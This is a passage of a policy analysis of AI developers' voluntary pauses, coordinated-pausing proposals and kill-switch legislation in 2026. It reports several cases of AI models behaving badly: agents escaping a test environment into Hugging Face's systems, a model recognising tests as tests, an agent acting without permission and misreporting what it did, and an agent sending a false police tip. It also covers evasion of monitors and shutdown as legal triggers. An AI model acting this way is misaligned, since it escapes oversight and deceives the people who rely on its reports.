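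By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Some high-risk environments remained off pending manual review, and others pending a newer version of the classifier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting the halt on outside tests, while Gizmodo wrote that the company hadn't specified when it would.

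Anthropic published no figure for the cost of the pause. Gizmodo noted that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary. That effort began in early April, months before the company disclosed the incidents, so it isn't part of the pause's cost.

Axios reported that, before these disclosures, Anthropic had argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate reason to pause as long as its safeguards were followed. The incidents exposed a weakness in that argument because they took place in test environments run by other organisations. A company may follow its own procedures while a partner's test still has a route to the outside world.

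### How the stops compare

The table also includes Anthropic's pause of 30 November 2026. In every case, the company named in the first column made the decision.

| What the company stopped | Was the public using it? | How long it lasted | Known cost | What allowed work or service to resume | Did a published commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Permanent | No figure | OpenAI restored the earlier version | No |
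| OpenAI: GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes | Days, for paying users | Users' protests | The protests | No |
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-horizon model, 2026 | No | No dates given | No figure | New tests and monitoring | None cited |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release, summer 2026 | No | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", including other security work | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Possibly in part |
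| OpenAI: training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models, September 2026 | No | Less than 11 days for most work | One abandoned model and much computing power | Repairs, simulated attacks and no internet access | Possibly in part |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Permanent | An improved model arrived weeks late | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | It fits the promise of May 2025 |
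| Anthropic: hacking tests and some training, summer 2026 | No | Several weeks for most training | No figure | New monitoring and reviews | No |
| Anthropic: new releases and early training, November 2026 | No | Six weeks for the training | Research time and delayed sales | For the training, the end of the six weeks | No |

The two entries marked "possibly in part" depend on the rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework about safeguards during development for models with a Critical ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have such an ability, which could have obliged it to stop some of its work on Astra. But the company was already rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing text. A reader of the old framework could not have predicted that a break-in would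 lead to a two-week pause, or when the pause would end.

### Do developers pay for safety, or stop what is cheap?

One interpretation of this record is that developers will make sacrifices for safety. In less than a year, OpenAI gave up weeks of training, a model it had been training and a finished flagship model, and it took on the permanent expense of monitoring. Anthropic also suspended work. Nobody had ordered either company to stop, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

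A more sceptical interpretation is that companies stop what they can stop with little loss and keep their products running. OpenAI released its most capable model between two pauses. According to Gangwar, it also launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September incident. During a pause in training, customers continue to pay, and the company can reassign some of its researchers and computers. If it has to withdraw the product it sells, it loses the revenue from that product, and reassigning researchers and computers does little to offset the loss.

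By the earlier formula, a developer's willingness to accept a cheap pause is little evidence that it would accept an expensive shutdown. If it accepts a pause costing $0.1bn, that shows only that it expected to lose more than $0.1bn otherwise. It would refuse a shutdown costing $0.9bn if the expected loss were $0.2bn, but agree if the loss were $2bn. Ten more pauses at the same price would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

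But the pattern of stops doesn't show that the sceptical interpretation is right and the companies were protecting their revenue. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them. A company that cared only about safety would also have stopped training and testing first, and might well have kept its products running if their safeguards were working. We would need to see how a company responds to a serious danger in a widely used product to tell the two interpretations apart.

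The shelved release comes closest to such a test, because GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly a product. Yet its faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, who don't want an agent that acts without permission and then misreports what it has done. Selling it could have damaged their trust in OpenAI, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least once people saw through the flattery. A developer has less reason to withdraw a model that helps criminals attack strangers, because its paying customers may be happy with it and most of the harm falls on other people.

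OpenAI was also under outside pressure when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The Korea Times reported that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without additional safeguards, and that an OpenAI executive was due to appear before an Australian government committee because the company's models had got into government websites. The decision can still fairly be called voluntary, since nobody had required it, but OpenAI might decide differently if regulators weren't watching.

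Outsiders could rarely observe these stops while they were happening. OpenAI disclosed the pause of its long-horizon model several weeks after restoring access, and announced its two-week training pause once it was over. Anthropic reported its own training pause when most of the work had resumed. If a company considered a pause and decided against it, outsiders might never have known, so the public record probably makes developers look more willing to stop than they are.

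The evidence, including the stops in the table, lacks a case in which a developer withdrew a flagship product without being ordered to, when customers depended on it and no replacement was ready. Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica early, when few customers depended on them. GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, but each time OpenAI removed a version of it, the company had another model to offer them.

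## Competition between developers and proposals to stop together

Competition makes a shutdown more expensive if customers switch to a rival for good, and less useful if the rival's model is just as dangerous. Both problems would shrink if competitors stopped at the same time. Researchers, employees of AI companies and the head of Anthropic have proposed ways for developers to slow down or stop together. Most of these proposals concern the development of new models, but some of the reasoning also applies to models already in use.

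### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

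A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But with n equal teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

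s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader that is ahead by D, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than D below the leader's. It has no reason to do so as long as the leader's safety is at most D/e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

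Applying these formulas with µ = 1 gives the following risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. A higher µ always does too, because teams then gain relatively little by cutting precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one. With µ at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

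The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This complicates proposals that rely on openness, since a developer that publishes its progress may lead a close rival to take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement that could make them all safer.

The race model covers development but not shutdown, because the race ends when one team finishes, before any team has customers or a product that it could withdraw. The model does show how competition can lead a team to accept a risk of disaster that it would rather avoid.

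Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes similar pressure on real companies. Each week that a developer waits, its rivals can release something better and attract its customers, investors and researchers. She reports that the people testing Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway, which is consistent with competitive pressure, but the company had also strengthened its safeguards and may have thought they were enough.

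### Two developers with the same flaw

Products already on sale require a different model of competition. Suppose two developers run AI models that share a dangerous flaw. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and include each developer's revenue and its own share of the expected harm.

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the other keeps running | Its payoff if the other stops |
|---|---|---|
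| Keep running | 4 | 11 |
| Stop | 1 | 8 |

Each developer gets 3 more by keeping its model running, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep their models running and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if they both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

A penalty of more than 3 for running makes stopping the better choice for each developer, whatever its rival does. If the penalty is 4, running is worth 0 when the rival runs and 7 when it stops, while stopping is worth 1 and 8, so both stop and neither incurs the penalty. The penalty has to apply to both developers, because if only one faces it, that developer stops and gets 1 while its rival keeps running and gets 11.

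One developer could instead promise to stop if the other does, and otherwise to keep running. If the other believes this, it expects a payoff of 8 for stopping and 4 for running, so it stops. The developer that made the promise is then tempted to break it, because running alone would raise its payoff from 8 to 11. The promise is therefore credible only if the developer would lose more than 3 by breaking it.

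A developer must also be able to tell whether the other has really stopped. Suppose it detects secret running with probability q and responds by running too. Cheating then gives the other developer an expected payoff of 4q + 11(1 − q), which is less than the 8 it would get by stopping only if q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

The example is misleading if only one model has the flaw. The developer of the sound model has no reason to stop, and customers who switch to that model are safer. The developer of the flawed model may still be unwilling to lose customers, but a joint agreement wouldn't help.

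Liability or customers' attitudes could also remove the dilemma. Running would no longer be worthwhile if courts made each developer pay for harm that its payoff currently leaves out, and the expected bill exceeded 3. The same would be true if developers that stop gained extra business worth more than 3.

The example may also exaggerate how much a rival gains. Competitors don't seem to have profited much when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. If running alone were worth 7 instead of 11, a developer would prefer to stop as long as it expected the other to stop too. The two would then need to reassure each other, but they wouldn't need a penalty.

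### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme of this kind at GovAI in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
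4. The developer contains the model and finds out why it failed, and all the developers add safeguards where they need them.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under the scheme, participants would halt training and new releases, and restrict access to similar models they have already deployed. They would also withhold related research so that nobody else could use it to build the same capability.

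Of the joint proposals, this one comes closest to a shared emergency shutdown, but it has gaps. Developers could restrict access to a model without withdrawing it. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify which models count as similar, and competitors could argue about that for weeks. The trigger is a failed test, so a danger that appears only in use, like the hijacked requests in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, would not lead to a response until someone had written a test for it.

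Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes sure that developers comply.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Money or prestige may matter more |
| Contract between developers | Contractual penalties | The developers | A developer can pay and carry on |
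| Shared auditor | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor | Developers may not want to give one body so much power |
| Law | Fines | A regulator | Harder to achieve than a contract |

They favour the shared auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models, tell the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. With several auditors, agreeing on a common threshold would be harder, and a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

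Alaga and Schuett think a pause might cost a developer billions of dollars, so the penalty in a contract would have to be as large. They also doubt that developers would sign such a contract. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the experts could agree with this principle without giving anything up.

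A joint stop may also be illegal. Antitrust law generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly be beneficial. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

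Regulators would have reason to be suspicious of a joint withdrawal. In the two-developer example, both companies double their payoffs by withdrawing their products together. An outsider who couldn't see the flaw would see two competitors profiting from restricting supply. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could make its own agreement with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, which might avoid the antitrust problem. They add that they aren't antitrust experts. Developers would need a legal exemption or official advice beforehand, because nobody would have time to settle the question in an emergency.

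### From the July letter to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" drew more than 1,300 signatures from employees of every frontier AI company in the United States. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

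Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress interpret the letter as a call to create the option of slowing down. The letter concerns AI systems that do the research for their successors, so a government could grant the request in full without shutting down any deployed model. Among other things, the signatories want someone to develop ways to verify a slowdown. They also want the effort to be international, but the letter does not bind their employers or any developer abroad.

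Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

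Amodei considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposes three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
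- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Agreed limits on progress would need government help, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes as an antitrust waiver. Until laws are in place, Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

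His plan doesn't include a joint shutdown. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and it doesn't mean withdrawing current products. Rodriguez similarly says that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to adopt the evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported the plan, but expected research to continue at the same speed and thought companies might keep new capabilities from the public instead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

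Verifying the pace of research would be difficult. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". The New Indian Express compares the problem to arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and the later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

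Withdrawing a deployed model would be much easier to verify. Anyone with an account can send the model a request and see whether it responds, and status pages recorded the end of Fable 5 the same night. A developer might still run the model internally or on a military network, but one that cheats to win customers has to let them use the product. The chance of detection would probably be far above the 43 per cent the example requires. Outsiders would have more trouble seeing the danger that should have triggered the stop.

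### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a developer might see that danger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

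Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Experts quoted by CNA also worry that AI companies choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developer and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

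Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

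Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. ITPro's coverage suggests more outside pressure, since OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord with the White House and California had just sued the company over its safety record.

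METR now works inside both companies and so resembles the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett wanted. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, could fill that role. But METR's announced job is to investigate and report, while their auditor would also warn the other developers when a model failed and tell every developer when it could resume.

The evaluators' work so far is also poorly suited to emergencies in deployed models. OpenAI's initial assessments concentrate on training and internal use, and a report published after four months would come too late for a danger that develops overnight. The evaluators could do more to support a joint shutdown if developers agreed in advance that a warning from METR would trigger one.

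### Developers outside the agreement

Any agreement leaves out some developers, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a single one might be enough to cause severe harm. The most important developers outside an American agreement would be those in China.

Amodei wants to talk with China while limiting its progress in AI. According to The New Indian Express, his essay sets out four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He also supports limits on sales of advanced chips to China and measures against distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

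The New Indian Express analyses this conflict using a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In other cases both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage, as in the example above when running alone is worth only 7.

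The newspaper thinks Amodei assumes this last situation and relies on chip controls to deal with it. In the preprint's model, however, the laggard stops racing when it starts to expect greater harm to itself from a catastrophe, and limiting its chips doesn't raise that expectation. This suggests that evidence about dangerous incidents may be worth sharing even with a rival. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could carry such evidence, though a warning would not oblige either side to stop anything.

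Published weights are a harder problem because developers cannot recall them. Alaga and Schuett propose that participants not publish the weights of frontier models. This would not bind developers who never join, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Measures against distillation might slow those companies down.

Open models also weaken other developers' incentive to stop together, because some customers would switch to open models if the closed ones disappeared. In the two-developer example, if enough customers left to push the payoff for stopping together from 8 to below 4, the two companies would no longer want a joint stop. An agreement is therefore most promising when the closed models share a fault that open models don't have, or an ability that open models haven't reached.

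### Should one company stop alone?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think one frontier company should shut down without waiting for the others. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would announce that its technology was too dangerous and that nobody knew how to make it safe. They argue that governments would have to take the warning seriously because the company had given up so much, and that other developers could no longer say that nobody was willing to go first.

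Critics of this idea say a careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Supporters reply that much of this research doesn't need the newest models, and that the company could even spend all its remaining money on it. In a milder version, the company would stop developing stronger models but keep selling its existing ones, which would bring in revenue and avoid disrupting customers.

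Sceptics reply that the public might not believe the announcement, and could easily conclude that the company was losing money or had fallen behind and wanted a noble excuse. A less scrupulous competitor could advertise that it had solved the problem, then hire the company's researchers and take over its customers. Investors might sue or replace the management, and a government that valued the technology for its armed forces might seize it.

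In the two-developer example, if the second developer would otherwise keep running its model, the first gets 4 by running, 8 if it stops and the second follows, and 1 if it stops alone. The first therefore gains by stopping only if the chance that the second will follow is above 43 per cent. With these payoffs the second has no reason to follow, because it gets 11 by running alone. The first developer's announcement would have to change the second's view of the danger or prompt a government to step in.

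Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can do more good by staying in the race, because other developers copy its safety practices when they see that these attract employees and customers. He thinks this works best if the company is in the lead. He calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

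Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if safe development became impossible, or why Anthropic would then stop. The promise to stop has no stated trigger and no penalty for breaking it. Supporters of a company stopping alone similarly ask any company that says it would shut down under some circumstances, but not now, what those circumstances would be.

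The dispute is about closing a company or ending its research. Withdrawing a single dangerous model is a much smaller step, and if the fault is specific to that model, the developer has reason to withdraw it whether or not others follow.

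## Laws that would order a shutdown

A law can make a developer withdraw a model it would rather keep running, whatever its competitors do. The United States still had no statute written for that purpose in early December 2026, which is why the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's analysis of that order as showing that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

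A law can require developers to keep a working shutdown switch and can also name someone who may order them to use it. Politicians largely disagree about the second provision.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier.

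The measure applies to AI systems that took more than $100m of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through an API or a hosted service, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500m from the technology in the previous calendar year. Both Anthropic and a cloud company that resells Claude could therefore be covered, but a developer that only publishes model weights would not be.

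A literal reading of the revenue test might leave out a developer's newest model, which people understand least, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. Adding up the revenue from all of a developer's large models would make more sense. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules through its cybersecurity agency. The rules would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular users or kinds of use, and shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one ability, or moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections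 framework", which echoes the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 proposal.

A fallback model could matter more than the shutdown switch. In the earlier cost illustration, having one reduced the developer's cost of a three-week shutdown from $3bn to $0.9bn. But the bill only requires DHS to consider making fallback models mandatory. It doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and DHS's detailed standards for carrying one out would be voluntary.

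A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that one had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check this by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for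 an order and no test for lifting one.

The bill does not require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model without an order, so until one arrives, the developer's executives would decide whether to withdraw it, as they do now.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. The bill also has two Republican cosponsors, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, according to the bill-tracking website PolicyRisk. But the president will still be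 a Republican, and Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Incidents the bill might miss

A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill as drafted might not cover either event.

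DHS could order a shutdown only after one of four things had happened:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100m of economic damage;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

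All four count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal hacking test, so the exemption may apply to them. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, which leaves another gap because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

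DHS could answer both points. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and agents that have entered another company's computers are no longer in one, but the phrase "other structured testing" carries no such condition. On the second point, DHS could argue that OpenAI was covered because it already sold other large models, and that its unreleased model was covered too. A court might agree, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency. Congress could avoid the dispute by ending the exemption as soon as a system under test reaches an outsider's computer.

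The bill fits the Fable 5 case badly for a different reason. Amazon's researchers had shown that people could get past the model's safeguards, but no one had established that this had caused deaths or large losses. The model was also following its users' instructions, not a goal of its own. Officials could claim that a model that helps a hacker is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but that reading would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control. The bill also requires that an incident has already occurred, so DHS couldn't act on a test result that showed a disaster was likely.

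By contrast, a loss of control need not harm anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended behaviour by its models during internal testing. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that an agent sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and that Claude evaded online paywalls. If a deployed agent did the same, the Secretary could arguably declare a loss of control and then act against the model. The order would have to be proportionate, but the bill doesn't define what that means for a minor incident. DHS could therefore respond to a minor fault in a deployed model but not to strong evidence of a coming disaster.

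An order to one developer might also fail to stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the program around a model, called the harness, is small and can run almost anywhere. If the harness loses its connection to one company's model, it can switch to another's. This is a serious problem if a criminal wrote the harness, but not if the fault is in the first model, because the replacement won't necessarily share it.

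### What defiance would cost

The bill caps fines at $2m for each day a company breaks the rules and $20m for each day it defies an emergency order. In the cost illustration, the model has to stay off for three weeks, so a developer that kept it running throughout would owe at most $420m. With a fallback model, the penalty needed to change the developer's decision was just over $0.4bn, so the maximum fine would barely be enough. Without a fallback, the penalty had to exceed $2.5bn, about six times the maximum.

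Even with a fallback, defiance would be profitable again if the developer's revenue were 3 per cent higher. The Secretary could also impose less than the maximum fine, since the bill requires the department to consider a company's good faith and previous record. If the company thought it had only an even chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine would be $210m.

These sums leave out other pressures to comply. The Attorney General could sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order would face much more serious consequences than one that owed a fine. Anthropic obeyed the June letter the same evening, though that letter threatened criminal penalties, which the bill doesn't contain. Few large companies would openly defy the government for three weeks, and a company that objected would be more likely to try to prevent an order.

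A developer could avoid a shutdown cheaply by not reporting an incident. It could legally wait 15 days before reporting. If it reported after three weeks, it would be six days late and owe at most $12m, compared with the $0.9bn that a shutdown would have cost. If it hid the incident for a year, the maximum would reach $700m, so the deterrent depends on how likely DHS is to find out. Congress could strengthen the deterrent by shortening the deadline or by punishing concealment as severely as defiance of a shutdown order.

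An exception for honest mistakes could also excuse the most important failure, a shutdown switch that doesn't work in a real emergency. A violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The developer could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch, which is longer than the emergency in the illustration.

The bill would probably do better at getting developers to build switches. A company that never built one could owe $730m a year, and OpenAI has already installed one for its research computers, though no law required it.

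### What California vetoed, passed and proposed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a shutdown switch for models that cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to be capable of a "full shutdown", meaning they could stop training the model and stop running every copy and modified version under their control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the switch, and to consider whether using it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

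SB 1047 went further than the federal bill by applying from the start of training, so it would have covered unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised SB 1047 (Jackson 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses a similar threshold. A 2025 expert report on AI policy for California didn't mention a kill switch. By September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom was asking a new panel to study one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

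In the meantime he had signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, to "implement" and "comply with" it. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation. Nobody can order a shutdown under this law, but if a company's framework says it will withdraw a model in certain circumstances, the company breaks the law if it doesn't.

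The company still writes the framework, so SB 53 could encourage weaker promises. Because the state can sue the company for breaking a promise in it, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". The law does little to make a strong promise credible, because a $1m fine is tiny compared with the $0.4bn needed in the illustration. But such a small fine also gives companies little reason to weaken their promises. They may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, or about what its documents would reveal.

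There is little evidence on whether laws like SB 53 lead developers to weaken their commitments. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave reasons other than the law. It had also published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Other developers could do the same, putting only commitments they are sure they can keep in the legal document and more ambitious ones in a policy that nobody can enforce.

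A legislature could prevent this by deciding itself what a framework must contain. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that California's latest proposal would have the state, not the companies, set minimum standards, with independent testing during a model's training and after its release.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report that Newsom presented in November 2026, proposes letting officials order an immediate halt if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate what had gone wrong.

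Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the state would step in only if a company was unable or unwilling to contain a grave danger itself. Its shutdown order would stay in force during an appeal, though the company could ask a judge to suspend it. Companies would have to work out containment procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training and disable agents. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

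The deadline for reporting a serious incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. This would remove most of the advantage of staying silent. In a three-week emergency, officials could learn of the danger while they still had almost all of that time to act.

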